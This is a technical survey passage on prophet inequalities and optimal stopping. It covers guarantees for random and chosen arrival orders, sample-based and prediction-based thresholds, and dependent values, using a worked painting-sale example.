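Computer scientists call the random-order game the prophet secretary problem, because candidates in the secretary problem also arrive in random order. The single-threshold rule for identically distributed values also works here and has the same guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. The gambler sets the threshold so that the probability that no value reaches it is exactly 1/e, tossing a coin to decide ties if necessary. Correa and colleagues credit this result to Ehsani, Hajiaghayi, Kesselheim and Singla.

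The proof for identical values relied on the fact that the gambler's chance of reaching a given step doesn't depend on which values came earlier. Here it does, so the proof has to average over the orders. Give each value an arrival time drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. Let α be the probability that no value reaches the threshold, and suppose that value i arrives at time t. Another value j can end the game before then only if it arrives before t and reaches the threshold. If Fj is the probability that j falls short of the threshold, then j leaves the gambler free with probability

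1 − t + t·Fj ≥ Fj^t.

Multiplying over all the other values shows that the gambler is still free at time t with probability at least α^t. The average of α^t over all arrival times is

∫₀¹ α^t dt = (1 − α)/(−ln α).

For any amount above the threshold, the gambler's chance of getting at least that much is therefore at least this fraction of the prophet's. For a smaller amount, any sale gives the gambler at least that much, and a sale happens with probability 1 − α. Both bounds equal 1 − 1/e when α = 1/e.

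For the painting, this rule always accepts 12 and 20 and accepts 10 with probability 0.16. In random order it averages 8.63, which is 72 percent of the prophet's average of 12. Always accepting 10 as well would raise the average to 9.85, so the threshold is too high here, as it was for the ten uniform values.

### From two thresholds to the 0.688 rule

Choosing α involves a compromise, because a higher threshold leaves the gambler free to take a large value later but raises the risk of ending with nothing. Using two thresholds reduces this conflict. Correa and colleagues set the threshold for the first half of the sequence so that the largest value falls below it with probability 0.3849, then lower it for the second half so that this probability is 0.3406.

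If the largest value reaches the threshold in force when it arrives, a sale is certain, because the gambler takes either that value or an earlier one. The largest value is equally likely to arrive in either half, so the chance of a sale is at least 1 − (0.3849 + 0.3406)/2 = 0.637. The gambler's chance of getting more than a given amount is at least 0.637 times the prophet's if the amount is above both thresholds, and at least 0.706 times if it is between them. The guarantee rises by only half a percentage point, but it exceeds the limit for a single threshold.

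Correa, Saona and Ziliotto (2018), in *Prophet Secretary Through Blind Strategies*, raised the guarantee to 0.669 by lowering the threshold throughout the sequence. Their strategies are "blind" because the thresholds depend only on the distribution of the largest value and how much of the sequence has passed, not on which buyer is making the offer. Elfarouk Harb later raised the guarantee to 0.6724. No blind strategy can guarantee more than 0.675.

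This limit exists because a blind strategy uses the same thresholds whether one buyer or a thousand account for the largest offer. No single schedule of thresholds suits both cases, because the owner should accept the offer whenever it comes if only one buyer matters, but should be choosy early on if there are many buyers who rarely offer anything.

*Prophet Secretary and Matching* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) passed the limit with a rule that also depends on which value has arrived. When a value arrives, the rule "activates" it with a probability that depends on its identity, its amount and the time, and the gambler takes the first activated value. For most values, the rule sets a rate of activation that changes once during the sequence. The probability of activating a value at a given moment then declines over time, because the rule allows for the chance that it would have activated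 the value earlier. This decline hardly matters for a value that is rarely the largest, and if every value is rarely the largest, the rule guarantees 0.694.

If the activation probability declined for a value that is often the largest, the algorithm would refuse that value too often late in the sequence. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the value most likely to be the largest separately, setting its activation probability directly in three stages. They then choose everything else using only two numbers that describe this value, one of which is its probability of being the largest. The resulting guarantee of 0.688 was still the best known for random order in October 2026.

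### Why random order can't guarantee 0.745

One instance shows that the gambler can't do as well in random order as with identically distributed values. It has n long shots, each worth n with probability 1/n² and otherwise 0, and one sure value γ between 0 and 1. For large n, the long shots contribute about 1 to the prophet's average. Almost always they are all 0 and the prophet takes γ, so the prophet averages about 1 + γ.

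The gambler takes any long shot that succeeds, so the only decision is whether to take γ when it arrives. Soto and Verdugo (2024), in *Prophet Upper Bounds for Online Matching and Auctions*, describe this decision with arrival times. If γ arrives at time t, the long shots still to come are worth 1 − t, so the gambler should take γ only if t is greater than 1 − γ. Taking it then adds γ − (1 − t) to the 1 that the gambler would average without it. Averaged over t, the gambler's expected reward is

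1 + ∫ (γ − 1 + t) dt = 1 + γ²/2,

where the integral runs from 1 − γ to 1. The ratio (1 + γ²/2)/(1 + γ) is smallest when γ² + 2γ = 2, which gives γ = √3 − 1. The ratio is then also √3 − 1, or 0.732. In this worst case, the gambler refuses the sure value if it arrives in the first 27 percent of the sequence.

Correa, Saona and Ziliotto found this limit, and two later papers lowered it by giving the long shots more possible amounts. Bubna and Chiplunkar (2022), in *Prophet Inequality*, reached 0.7254 by computing the best rule for an instance with 26 parameters. Giambartolomei, Mallmann-Trenn and Saona (2023), in *Prophet Inequalities: Separating Random Order from Order Selection*, reached 0.7235 with a much simpler instance and without a simulation. That instance has one value that is always 0.789 and n others, each of which is n with probability 1/n², 1.24 with probability 0.421/n, and otherwise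 0.

For large n, the prophet averages 1.944 in this instance and the gambler 1.406. The 1.24 makes the gambler's decision harder, because whether to take it depends on whether the sure value has already passed. If the sure value is still to come, the best rule refuses 1.24 during the first fifth of the sequence. Otherwise, it accepts 1.24 almost from the start.

The best possible guarantee for random order therefore lies between 0.688 and 0.7235. Every known hard instance combines one large value with many small ones, which is why the 0.688 rule treats the most important value separately.

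### What the gambler knows about the order

"Random order" can mean that the gambler learns the whole order before the first value, learns only which value has just arrived, or sees only the amounts. Correa and colleagues show with three values that this information can matter. Value A is 5/4 with probability 1/5 and otherwise 0, B is always 1/2, and C is almost always 0 but occasionally so large that its mean is 1. Suppose A arrives first and is 5/4. The gambler can expect 1 from the other two values if B comes next and nearly 3/2 if C does, so a gambler who knows the order should accept A in the first case and refuse it in the second.

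The painting's owner doesn't need this information, because thresholds of 8 for the first arrival and 4 for the second are optimal in all six orders. An owner who sees only the amounts still averages 10.33.

The limits of 0.732 and 0.7254 hold even if the gambler knows the order in advance. According to Bubna and Chiplunkar, the limit of 0.7235 applies only if the gambler learns the order as the values arrive. Blind strategies never use a buyer's identity, so their guarantees hold even if the gambler sees only the amounts. To use the 0.688 rule, however, the gambler must know who is making each offer.

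### Random order makes the best rule hard to compute

With a fixed order, the expected value of continuing is a single number at each step. If buyers arrive in random order, it depends on which of them remain, so backward induction has to compute it for every possible set of remaining buyers. There are 8 such sets for three buyers and more than a billion for thirty.

Teng and Yang (2026) proved in *Computational Hardness of Online Stochastic Matching* that computing the best rule is #P-hard. A fast method for computing it could also be used to count the solutions of many problems for which even finding one solution seems to take exponential time, so there is probably no fast method.

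Their proof uses many values that are either 0 or 1, where value i is 1 with a very small probability a_i, and one value x between 0 and 1 that is known in advance. The gambler accepts any 1. If x arrives before any 1 has appeared, the gambler should accept it if x exceeds the chance that a remaining value is 1, which is almost exactly the sum of the remaining a_i. Raising x slightly therefore raises the gambler's best average payoff at a rate equal to the probability of accepting x. As x passes a target number b, this rate jumps by an amount that depends on how many subsets of the a_i add up to b. Computing the best average payoff at three points near b is enough to count those subsets, which is a #P-hard problem. With a second known value added, finding the gambler's best rule is just as hard.

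The difficulty applies only to exact answers. In 2023, Dütting and others gave a polynomial-time method that comes as close to the best rule as desired, although its running time grows extremely fast as the allowed error shrinks.

### Choosing the order

Theodore Hill proved in 1983 that an owner who can invite the buyers in any order does just as well by fixing the whole order in advance as by choosing each buyer after hearing the previous offers. A refused offer is gone and gives no information about the remaining buyers, so the best way to continue doesn't depend on its amount. Hill also proved that choosing the order can at most double the owner's best average. For the painting, choosing the order raises the average from 9 to at most 12.

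If each value is either 0 or its own fixed positive amount, the best order is decreasing by positive amount, whatever the probabilities. The gambler takes the first value that isn't 0, which is always the largest, and so does as well as the prophet. For the painting's buyers, decreasing order of mean offer is the worst of the six orders. In *On optimal ordering in the optimal stopping problem*, Agrawal, Sethuraman and Zhang (2019) note that ordering by mean or by variance does not give the best order in general.

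If each value has two possible amounts, neither of which has to be 0, Agrawal and colleagues find the best order in a number of steps that grows as the square of the number of values. They prove that this order secures at least 0.8 of the prophet's reward and that no larger fraction can be guaranteed. Correa and colleagues give an example with two values. One is 0 or 2 with equal chance, and the other is 1/ε with a tiny probability ε and otherwise 1. The gambler averages about 2 in either order, while the prophet averages nearly 2.5. When two values are drawn from the same distribution, the gambler does better, since the best rule always secures at least 0.854 of the prophet's reward.

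Finding the best order is NP-hard even when each value has only three possible amounts, so a fast exact method is unlikely. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for values that can be 0, 1 or some amount in between that differs from value to value. In their instances, the mean of a value, given that it isn't 0, is the same for every value. The best plan is then to split the values into two groups, accept only a 1 from the first group, and accept anything positive from the second.

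The order within each group doesn't matter, so the whole problem is to find the best split. In the version of the proof by Correa and colleagues, each value i has a whole number ai greater than 1, and there is a target number B. Their probabilities make the average reward equal to

1 − (p + B²/p)/(z(B² + 1)),

where p is the product of the numbers in the second group and z is the product of all the numbers. The reward is highest when p = B. The best order therefore shows whether some of the numbers multiply to exactly B, which is an NP-hard question. For the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 6, the values with 2 and 3 should come last.

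This plan earns 0.98919, while putting only the value with 5 last earns 0.98901. So a nearly best order can be good enough in practice, and polynomial-time methods can come as close to the best order as desired.

Finding the best order is difficult because the chooser must accept or refuse each value immediately. In Pandora's box, where the searcher can return to an earlier prize, the reservation prices give the best order.

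### How much the choice of order guarantees

Choosing the order is at least as good as a random order, because the gambler can choose an order at random. It can't guarantee more than 0.745, the limit for values drawn from the same distribution, because the order makes no difference there. From 2010 to 2018, the method with the best guarantee took a threshold for each value from the ex-ante relaxation and visited the values in decreasing order of threshold. It guarantees 1 − 1/e of the relaxation's value, the most that any method can guarantee against that benchmark.

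In 2022, Bo Peng and Zhihao Gavin Tang reached a guarantee of 0.7251 by drawing a random arrival time for each value from a distribution designed for that value. The gambler sees the values in order of arrival time, and the threshold falls over time. Bubna and Chiplunkar found an instance in which this method does no better than 0.7251. They then reached 0.7258 by giving each value its own falling threshold. This is just above 0.7254, their upper limit on what a random order can guarantee, so they were the first to show that choosing the order guarantees more.

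Peng and Tang (2026), in *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D*, widened this margin considerably with a guarantee of 0.74500001. Their design requires the gambler's chance of taking a value, whatever its amount, to be exactly Γ times its chance of being the largest. Summed over all the values, this makes the gambler's expected reward exactly Γ times the prophet's. A larger Γ requires the values to arrive with higher probability, and the design fails when a value would need to arrive with probability above 1.

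Peng and Tang first used a rule that treats rarely winning values as if they were identical. It guarantees about 0.739 but can't reach 0.745, because it falls short when one value is a dependable fallback that is always the largest when nothing good turns up and almost never the largest otherwise. AI systems then found a modified rule, specified by 69 whole numbers, and a computer-assisted proof of its guarantee. Peng and Tang say they don't yet understand conceptually why it works, but regard it as strong evidence that the gambler can reach the full limit for identical values.

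| How the values arrive | Best guarantee | Best known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random order | 0.688 | 0.7235 |
| Order chosen by the gambler | 0.74500001 | 0.74544 |
| Identical distributions | 0.74544 | 0.74544 |

The random arrival times are a device for the proof. For any set of distributions, at least one fixed order does at least as well as the random mixture does on average, so a gambler who could find the best order would get at least the same guarantee.

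Even a very limited choice of order helps. Arsenis, Drosis and Kleinberg proved in 2021 that, for any order, a chooser who can pick either that order or its reverse can guarantee at least 0.618 of the prophet's reward. A seller who can only decide which end of a queue to start from is therefore guaranteed more than half.

### What knowing the order is worth

Sometimes the order is neither random nor chosen by the gambler, and the gambler doesn't know it in advance. This doesn't lower the worst-case guarantee, because a single threshold guarantees at least half the prophet's expected value in every order, and no rule can guarantee more even when the gambler knows the order. In ordinary cases, not knowing the order can reduce the gambler's expected value, but the worst-case comparison with the prophet doesn't show this loss.

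*Who is Next in Line?* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) compares a gambler who doesn't know the order with the best rule for someone who does. The order-competitive ratio is the worst-case fraction of that rule's average that the gambler gets. In the paper's example, the values are a sure √2, a sure 1 and a long shot with a mean of 1. The √2 arrives first, and the other two follow in whichever order is worse for the gambler. If the gambler accepts the √2, the long shot comes next and the sure 1 last, so someone who knew the order would have waited and averaged nearly 2. If the gambler refuses it, the sure 1 comes next and the long shot last, so the gambler averages 1, while someone who knew the order would have taken the √2. Either way, the gambler gets about 0.707 of what knowing the order would have earned.

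Ezra and colleagues compare the gambler with someone who knows the order and can change thresholds along the way. They prove that a gambler who doesn't toss coins can always secure 0.618 of that person's average winnings, and that this is the most such a gambler can guarantee. At each step, their rule computes two thresholds from the remaining values and uses the higher one. One is 0.618 times the average of the largest remaining value, which estimates what the gambler could earn if the remaining order were favourable. The other is a similar estimate for an unfavourable order. No fixed threshold achieves 0.618 by this measure, so it distinguishes between rules that look equally good against the prophet.

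If the gambler only wants the best chance of getting the largest value, the fraction rises to 0.806. For average reward, a rule can do better by using randomness. Chen, Sun and Tang (2024), in *Setting Targets is All You Need*, give a rule that guarantees 0.732 by picking a random target for what someone who knew the order would earn. They also prove that no rule can guarantee more than 0.829, so in the worst case, not knowing the order reduces the best achievable average by between 17 and 27 percent.

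## Setting thresholds from samples, averages or predictions

Every guarantee so far assumes that the gambler knows something about the distributions, if only the median of the largest value. A seller may know less, with only notes from an earlier sale, a dealer's forecast, or nothing to go on. A very small sample of past values is enough to keep the guarantee of one half, but the higher guarantees for identically distributed values and for random order require more data.

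### One past offer from each buyer

Suppose each of the painting's three buyers has bid once before on a similar painting, and each past bid came from the same distribution as that buyer's coming bid. The owner can set the threshold at the highest past bid and sell to the first buyer who beats it. Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg proved in *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* that this rule guarantees half of the prophet's reward when the values are independent. Wang (2018) had already stated the result in *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set of Samples*. The owner doesn't need to know which buyer made which past bid, and the guarantee holds even if an opponent who sees all the amounts picks the order in which the buyers arrive.

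To break ties, the rule attaches a random number between 0 and 1 to every past and new offer, and the higher number wins between equal offers. For the painting, the owner averages 8.5 if the highest past offer is 6 or 10, 6 if it is 12 and 2 if it is 20. The overall average is 6.2, just above the guaranteed 6. For the ten uniform values, the rule earns 0.466, or 51 percent of the prophet's average. The gambler leaves with nothing half the time, because the new maximum is as likely to fall below the old one as above it. Taking the last value if no earlier one was accepted raises the average to 0.705.

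The proof first draws two amounts from each distribution, then tosses a fair coin for each pair to decide which amount is the past sample and which is the real value. The two draws are interchangeable, so this doesn't change any probability, and once the amounts are fixed, only the coin tosses are random.

Suppose the pairs for the three buyers are 10 and 6, 12 and 0, and 20 and 0. In decreasing order, the amounts are 20, 12, 10, 6, 0, 0. The coins for the 20, the 12 and the 10 are independent, but the 6 shares a coin with the 10, so exactly one of the 10 and the 6 is real. The prophet takes the highest real amount, which is 20 with probability 1/2, 12 with probability 1/4, 10 with probability 1/8 and 6 with probability 1/8, for an average of 15.

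The gambler gets nothing if the 20 is a past offer. Otherwise the result depends on the highest past offer:

| Highest past offer | Probability | Gambler gets at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 12 | 1/4 | 20 |
| 10 | 1/8 | 12 |
| 6 | 1/8 | 10 |

This averages at least 7.75, which is more than half of 15. In general, let W1, W2, ... be all the amounts in decreasing order, and let Wk be the first whose partner is already on the list. The prophet averages

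W1/2 + W2/4 + ... + W(k−1)/2^(k−1) + Wk/2^(k−1),

and the gambler averages at least

W1/4 + W2/8 + ... + W(k−2)/2^(k−1) + W(k−1)/2^(k−1).

Each of the gambler's terms up to W(k−2) is exactly half of the prophet's corresponding term. The gambler's last term is at least half the sum of the prophet's last two, because W(k−1) is at least Wk. So the gambler gets at least half as much as the prophet for every possible set of amounts, and therefore also on average.

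A shorter proof by Ezra (2024), in *Prophet Inequality from Samples*, shows that the gambler also has at least half of the prophet's chance of getting any given amount x or more. Let F(x) be the probability that the largest value is below x, and let s be the highest past offer. If s is above x, the gambler gets more than x whenever some value beats s, which has probability 1 − F(s). If s is below x, the gambler may stop too early, but still gets x or more with probability at least (1 − F(x)) · F(s)/F(x). Since s has the same distribution as the largest value, F(s) is uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging over it gives

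F(x)(1 − F(x))/2 + (1 − F(x))²/2 = (1 − F(x))/2,

which is half of the prophet's chance.

The guarantee shrinks gradually with less than one sample per value. Ezra reports a result by Gravin, Li and Tang that if each sample is available only with probability p, the best possible guarantee is p/(1 + p), which is one third when p is one half.

More samples can cause a problem if nobody recorded which distribution each came from. Ezra considers a gambler who has k past draws from every distribution in one unlabelled pool. For large k, no rule can guarantee more than 0.4997. A pool with a thousand offers of 12 could come from one buyer who always offers 12 or from two who each do so half the time. The gambler should treat these cases differently. Ezra also finds the best rule that uses a sample of fixed rank as the threshold. It takes roughly the 0.567k-th highest sample, where 0.567 is the solution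 of x·e^x = 1, and guarantees 0.433. An owner who keeps separate records for each sale avoids the problem, because any one past sale supplies exactly one offer per buyer.

### One unknown distribution for all the values

If all n values come from the same unknown distribution, each refused value is a sample from it. The gambler can use the classic rule for the secretary problem, which refuses the first 37 percent of the values and then takes the first one that beats everything before it. This rule secures 1/e, or 0.368, of the prophet's reward. Correa, Dütting, Fischer and Schewior proved in 2019 that no rule guarantees a larger share for long sequences, even if the gambler also has samples drawn beforehand, as long as their number is a vanishing share of n.

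With n − 1 past samples, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e. One way to reach it is to keep a set of n − 1 amounts, starting with the past samples, and take a new value only if it beats them all. After a refusal, the gambler adds the refused value to the set and discards one of the n amounts at random. The new value and the set are n draws from one distribution, so the new value is the largest with probability exactly 1/n. When it is, it has the same distribution as the prophet's reward. A refusal reveals only that the new value wasn't the largest, which says nothing about how large the n amounts are, so the remaining n − 1 amounts are as good as fresh samples. The gambler therefore averages exactly

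(1 − (1 − 1/n)^n) · E[max Xi].

An owner with three such buyers and two past offers is thus sure of 70 percent of the prophet's average.

| Past samples for n values | Guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|
| none | 0.368 |
| n/2 | 0.552 |
| n − 1 | 0.632 |
| n, with a more elaborate rule | 0.671 |
| a large multiple of n | close to 0.745 |

Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg approach 0.745, the limit for a known distribution, by starting from the 2017 rule, which sets a probability of acceptance for every step. They turn each probability into a threshold by taking the sample of the corresponding rank. If the rule should accept a value with probability 1/n and there are 100n samples, the threshold is roughly the 100th highest sample. The resulting probability of acceptance is typically off by about 10 percent of the intended probability, however large n is, so the number of samples needs to grow only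 in proportion to n. They set each threshold slightly too high so that their rule rarely accepts a value that the exact rule would refuse. Earlier work needed on the order of n² samples. Their proof uses on the order of n/ε⁶ samples to come within ε of 0.745, and later work reduced this to n/ε.

### A constant number of samples per value

When the distributions differ and the values come in random order, one sample from each secures 0.635 of the prophet's reward. It was unclear whether a fixed number of samples per value, however many values there are, could bring the gambler close to the best possible ratio, especially since nobody knows what that ratio is. Cristi and Ziliotto (2023), in *Prophet Inequalities Require Only a Constant Number of Samples*, settled the question. Let C be the best ratio that a gambler who knows the distributions can guarantee in random order. Their theorem states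 that with k samples of each distribution, where k is at least of order 1/ε⁵, the gambler can achieve an expected reward of at least

(C − ε) · E[max Xi],

and can compute the rule in polynomial time. The same holds for a gambler who chooses the order, with C replaced by the best ratio for that problem.

The obstacle is that samples seldom reveal long shots. Cristi and Ziliotto take the instance that limits random order to 0.732, with one sure value γ = √3 − 1 and many long shots, and multiply the long shots by an unknown factor a. A constant number of samples per value will almost certainly contain only zeros from the long shots, so a stays unknown. Yet the gambler can still secure 0.732. Suppose the gambler takes every long shot that succeeds, and takes the sure value if it arrives after a share s of the sequence has passed. The gambler then collects the sure value with probability 1 −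 s, and on average a share

s + (1 − s²)/2

of what the long shots are worth. The two shares are equal when s = 2 − √3, or 27 percent of the sequence, and both are then 0.732. The gambler gets 73.2 percent of the prophet's average whatever a is.

The general proof shows that a gambler does not need to know the upper tails of the distributions, meaning the chances of very large amounts. A rule that chooses at random among several strategies does as well against the worst possible tails as a rule that uses knowledge of them. The rest of the proof uses samples to separate a few important values from the many that are rarely above zero, and treats the rarely positive ones as if they came from one distribution. The theorem is mainly of theoretical interest, because 1/ε⁵ is 100,000 for ε = 0.1.

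### Knowing only the average of the largest value

A threshold of half of E[max Xi] works for any order, so a gambler who knows only that average can guarantee half of it. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities*, study what else a gambler can do with this average. Their gambler also knows how many values will come, but nothing about any individual distribution, not even its mean. Knowing each value's mean wouldn't be enough to calculate E[max Xi]. The painting's offers have means of 8, 6 and 4, and with those means the largest offer could average anything from 8 to nearly 18.

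Their rule multiplies the known average by a curve that falls to zero by the end of the sequence, and takes the first value above that threshold. For identical distributions, even a straight line works well. Once a share t of the sequence has passed, the threshold is (1 − t) times the known average, which guarantees 0.6906 of the prophet's average. A curve of forty straight pieces, which starts at 0.742 and falls faster and faster, guarantees 0.7419, almost the best possible with full knowledge of the distribution. For the ten uniform values, the straight-line rule averages about 0.820, or 90 percent of the prophet's average.

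For values with different distributions in random order, Feng and colleagues reach a guarantee of 0.6902, slightly above the 0.688 for the rule that uses full distributions. The best possible guarantee for random order is now known to lie between 0.6902 and 0.7235. A simpler curve with two pieces guarantees 0.6385. It starts at 2/3, falls to 1/3 when two thirds of the sequence has passed, and then falls to zero. The painting's owner, knowing only that the best of three offers averages 12, can set a threshold for each of the first two buyers by multiplying 12 by the curve's value at the middle of that buyer's third of the sequence. This gives thresholds of 7 for the first buyer and 5 for the second, and the owner accepts whatever the last buyer offers. In all six orders, these thresholds give the same decisions as the optimal thresholds of 8 and 4, so the owner averages 10.33, as much as someone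 who knows every distribution.

Feng and colleagues also show that little room for improvement remains. No curve fixed in advance can guarantee more than 0.74197 for identical distributions or 0.6945 for random order. A rule that knows only the average falls short of 0.745 by some fixed amount, even if it reacts to the values it has seen.

The average usually has to be estimated from past sales. If the estimate is off by a fraction d in either direction, the threshold is (1 + d) or (1 − d) times half the true average. The lower bound from the baseline and the bonus then guarantees (1 − d)/2 of the prophet's reward, or 40 percent if the estimate is 20 percent off.

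Rare, very large offers can cause much larger errors. Suppose one buyer always offers 1, and the next offers 1,000,000 with probability 1/1000 and otherwise nothing. The best offer averages about 1,001, but in twenty past sales it was almost certainly 1 every time. An owner who sets the threshold at half the observed average then always accepts the 1. The one-sample rule breaks the tie at random, so it refuses the 1 half the time and earns about 500 on average.

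### Errors in an estimated distribution

A gambler may instead estimate the whole distribution and calculate thresholds as if the estimate were exact. Overestimates and underestimates then matter mainly through the probability of accepting a value. Take the single threshold for identical distributions, which each value should reach with probability 1/n. If the true probability is y/n, the gambler's guaranteed share is

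1 − e^(−y) if y is below 1, and (1 − e^(−y))/y if y is above 1.

The share falls from 0.632 to 0.582 if the gambler's acceptance probability is 20 percent higher than intended, and to 0.551 if it is 20 percent lower. It falls to 0.432 if the probability is twice as high as intended, and to 0.393 if it is half as high.

The thresholds depend on events of probability around 1/n, so the estimate must be accurate on that scale. Feng and colleagues quote a bound by Dütting and Kesselheim for values between 0 and 1. If the estimated probability of falling below any given amount is off by at most δ, the guarantee for identical distributions is at least

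0.745 − 5nδ/E[max Xi].

For the ten uniform values, an error of 0.001 lowers the guarantee to 0.69, and an error of 0.01 lowers it to about 0.20. The actual loss in a given case may be much smaller, but the factor n reflects a real difficulty. *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time* (Kehne and Kesselheim, 2025) proves that an error of order 1/n can make an estimate nearly worthless. In its example, the estimate gives every value as 0, but each value is actually non-zero with probability c/n for a constant c. About c non-zero values will arrive, and the estimate contains no information about their size. If c is large enough, the gambler can't guarantee much more than 1/e.

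### Guarding against a wrong distribution

A gambler who gets a distribution from an outside source may not know how far to trust it. In 2025, two teams studied what a single rule can guarantee both when the distribution is right and when it is completely wrong. Both teams assume that all values come from one distribution. Trusting the given distribution fully guarantees 0.745 when it is right and nothing when it is completely wrong, while the secretary rule guarantees 0.368 in both cases.

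The rule of Kehne and Kesselheim has three phases. The gambler refuses every value until a share τ1 of the sequence has passed. From τ1 to τ2, the gambler takes a value only if it is the best so far and exceeds a threshold computed from the supplied distribution. After τ2, the gambler takes any value that is the best so far.

If the supplied distribution is far too low, its threshold excludes nothing, and the rule is a secretary rule with a waiting period of τ1. If it is far too high, the gambler takes nothing in the middle phase, so the waiting period is τ2. A secretary rule that waits until τ takes the largest value, if it arrives at time t after τ, whenever the best of the earlier values arrived before τ. This has probability τ/t, and averaging over t gives

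∫ (τ/t) dt = τ · ln(1/τ),

where the integral runs from τ to 1. Kehne and Kesselheim choose τ1 and τ2 so that both waiting periods give the same share γ, and they prove that a wrong distribution can't push the gambler below it. If the distribution is right, the gambler secures

γ + e^(−τ1) − e^(−τ2).

For γ = 0.3, the gambler rejects every value in the first 17 percent of the sequence and stops using the supplied distribution after 61 percent. The guarantee is 0.60 if the distribution is right and 0.30 if it is wrong. Choosing at random, with suitable weights, between trusting the distribution fully and using the secretary rule would guarantee only 0.44 if the distribution is right and the same 0.30 if it is wrong.

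In *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the same three phases but lower the threshold during the middle one, and calculate the best way to lower it. They also consider a gambler who wants to maximize the chance of getting the largest value. That chance is 0.580 with a known distribution and 1/e without one, and they prove that no rule can achieve both.

Kehne and Kesselheim prove the corresponding result for the average reward. No rule can guarantee both 0.745 when the distribution it is given is right and 1/e when it is wrong. To reach 0.745 on the hardest instance, the gambler must usually accept a high value that appears very early. But the true distribution may instead produce such values often and much larger ones occasionally. The gambler can't tell the two cases apart when the first high value arrives, and accepting it means giving up the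 chance of a much larger one.

Suppose the distributions differ and the order is fixed. If the supplied distributions are wrong, the true values can be any sequence, so no rule can guarantee more than a share of order 1/n of the expected maximum. The one-sample rule still guarantees half in this setting because its samples come from the right distributions.

### Predicting the largest value

A forecast can also be about the actual outcome, as when a dealer who knows the buyers predicts the best offer in the coming sale. Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, study a gambler who has such a forecast and also knows the distributions. They assume the forecast never exceeds the largest value and is at least a fraction α of it. The gambler's threshold is the higher of a base threshold and the forecast.

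If the gambler knows α, the best possible guarantee is 1/(2 − α), which is one half for a useless forecast, two thirds for α = 1/2 and 1 for a perfect one. If the gambler doesn't know α, the base threshold must be low enough not to override a good forecast. Brüstle and colleagues set it so that three quarters of the largest value's average comes from cases where that value is above the threshold, which is 10 for the painting. Their rule guarantees at least 1/2 + α³/4, which rises from one half to three quarters as the forecast improves.

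A rule that guarantees half the prophet's average when forecasts are useless can't guarantee more than three quarters of it when they are perfect. Suppose a sure 1 comes first, followed by a long shot with a mean very slightly above 1, and the largest value is forecast to be 1. Either the forecast is perfect and the long shot will fail, or the forecast is uninformative. To guarantee half in case it is uninformative, the gambler can't take the 1 much more than half the time. If forecasts are perfect, the gambler then collects all of the long shot's value but only about half of the sure 1, for an average of about 1.5 against the prophet's 2.

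Forecasts that are too high are more dangerous, since a threshold above the largest value leaves the gambler with nothing. If the gambler knows that forecasts are at most 10 percent too high, dividing each by 1.1 prevents this with only a small loss. If forecasts for the individual values can be arbitrarily wrong, Brüstle and colleagues prove that the guarantee with right forecasts and the guarantee with wrong ones add up to at most 1. For example, a gambler guaranteed 0.9 when the forecasts are right can be guaranteed at most 0.1 when they are wrong.

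### Choosing a rule for the data at hand

The choice depends first on whether the seller can treat the buyers as interchangeable. If not, records from the same group of buyers are more useful than a larger pool of unlabelled offers.

| What the seller has | Rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One past sale to the same buyers | Threshold at its highest offer, with ties broken at random | 0.5 |
| Many past sales to the same buyers, who now come in any order | Threshold at the median of the highest offers, with a coin for ties | about 0.5 |
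| A reliable average of the highest offer, and buyers in random order | Threshold that falls from about two thirds of that average to zero | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| n interchangeable buyers, no records | Refuse 37 percent, then take the best so far | 0.37 |
| n interchangeable buyers, n − 1 past offers | Take an offer that beats all n − 1, and renew the set after each refusal | 0.63 |
| n interchangeable buyers, 100n or more past offers | Falling thresholds read from the ranks of past offers | close to 0.745 |
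| n interchangeable buyers, a distribution of doubtful origin | Three phases, as above | 0.60 if right, 0.30 if wrong |

A seller with enough records to estimate each buyer's distribution well should also run the backward induction on those estimates. The seller can then test the resulting thresholds and the rule from the table on past sales left out of the estimates, to see which earns more with these buyers.

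## When the assumptions fail: dependent values, costs, and offers that can be recalled

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that the values are independent and that the chooser may leave with nothing, knows how many values will come, and can never go back to a refused one. When values are dependent, a seller can know every buyer's distribution exactly and still set a poor threshold, because the separate distributions don't show how the offers depend on one another.

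### An example in which waiting is worth nothing

Suppose the painting is by an unknown artist whose reputation either soars or collapses between one buyer and the next. The first buyer offers 1. Each later offer is M times the previous one with probability 1/M, and zero otherwise. Once an offer is zero, all later offers are zero too.

If an owner refuses an offer of x, the next offer averages 1/M × Mx = x. Waiting therefore makes no difference on average, and every rule that ends by taking an offer earns exactly 1 on average. Mathematicians call such a sequence of offers a martingale.

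The prophet takes the last offer before the collapse. The offers climb as far as M^k with probability 1/M^k, and that climb adds M^k − M^(k−1) to the largest offer. Each of the n − 1 later buyers therefore adds 1 − 1/M to the prophet's average:

E[max Xi] = 1 + (n − 1)(1 − 1/M).

For three buyers, the prophet's average is 2 when M is 2, 2.8 when M is 10 and 2.98 when M is 100. As M grows, the prophet's average approaches n, the number of buyers, while the owner's stays at 1.

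The proof that half the prophet's average is a good threshold fails for dependent values because it multiplies a buyer's mean excess over the threshold by the probability of reaching that buyer. With three buyers and M = 10, the threshold is 1.4, so the owner refuses the 1 and takes a 10 if it comes. The baseline contributes 1.4 × 0.1 = 0.14, and the second buyer's bonus contributes 0.1 × 8.6 = 0.86. The third buyer's mean excess is 0.01 × 98.6 = 0.986, and the owner reaches that buyer with probability 0.9, so the proof adds another 0.89. But the owner reaches the third buyer only if the second offered nothing, and then the third offers nothing either. The owner therefore averages 1 instead of 1.89, less than the 1.4 that is half the prophet's average.

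When the values may be dependent, the chooser can be guaranteed only 1/n of the prophet's expected value. Picking one of the n values at random, without looking, achieves this on average whether or not the values are independent. *Prophet Inequalities via Linear Programming* (2026) extends this guarantee to choosers who face constraints other than taking a single value.

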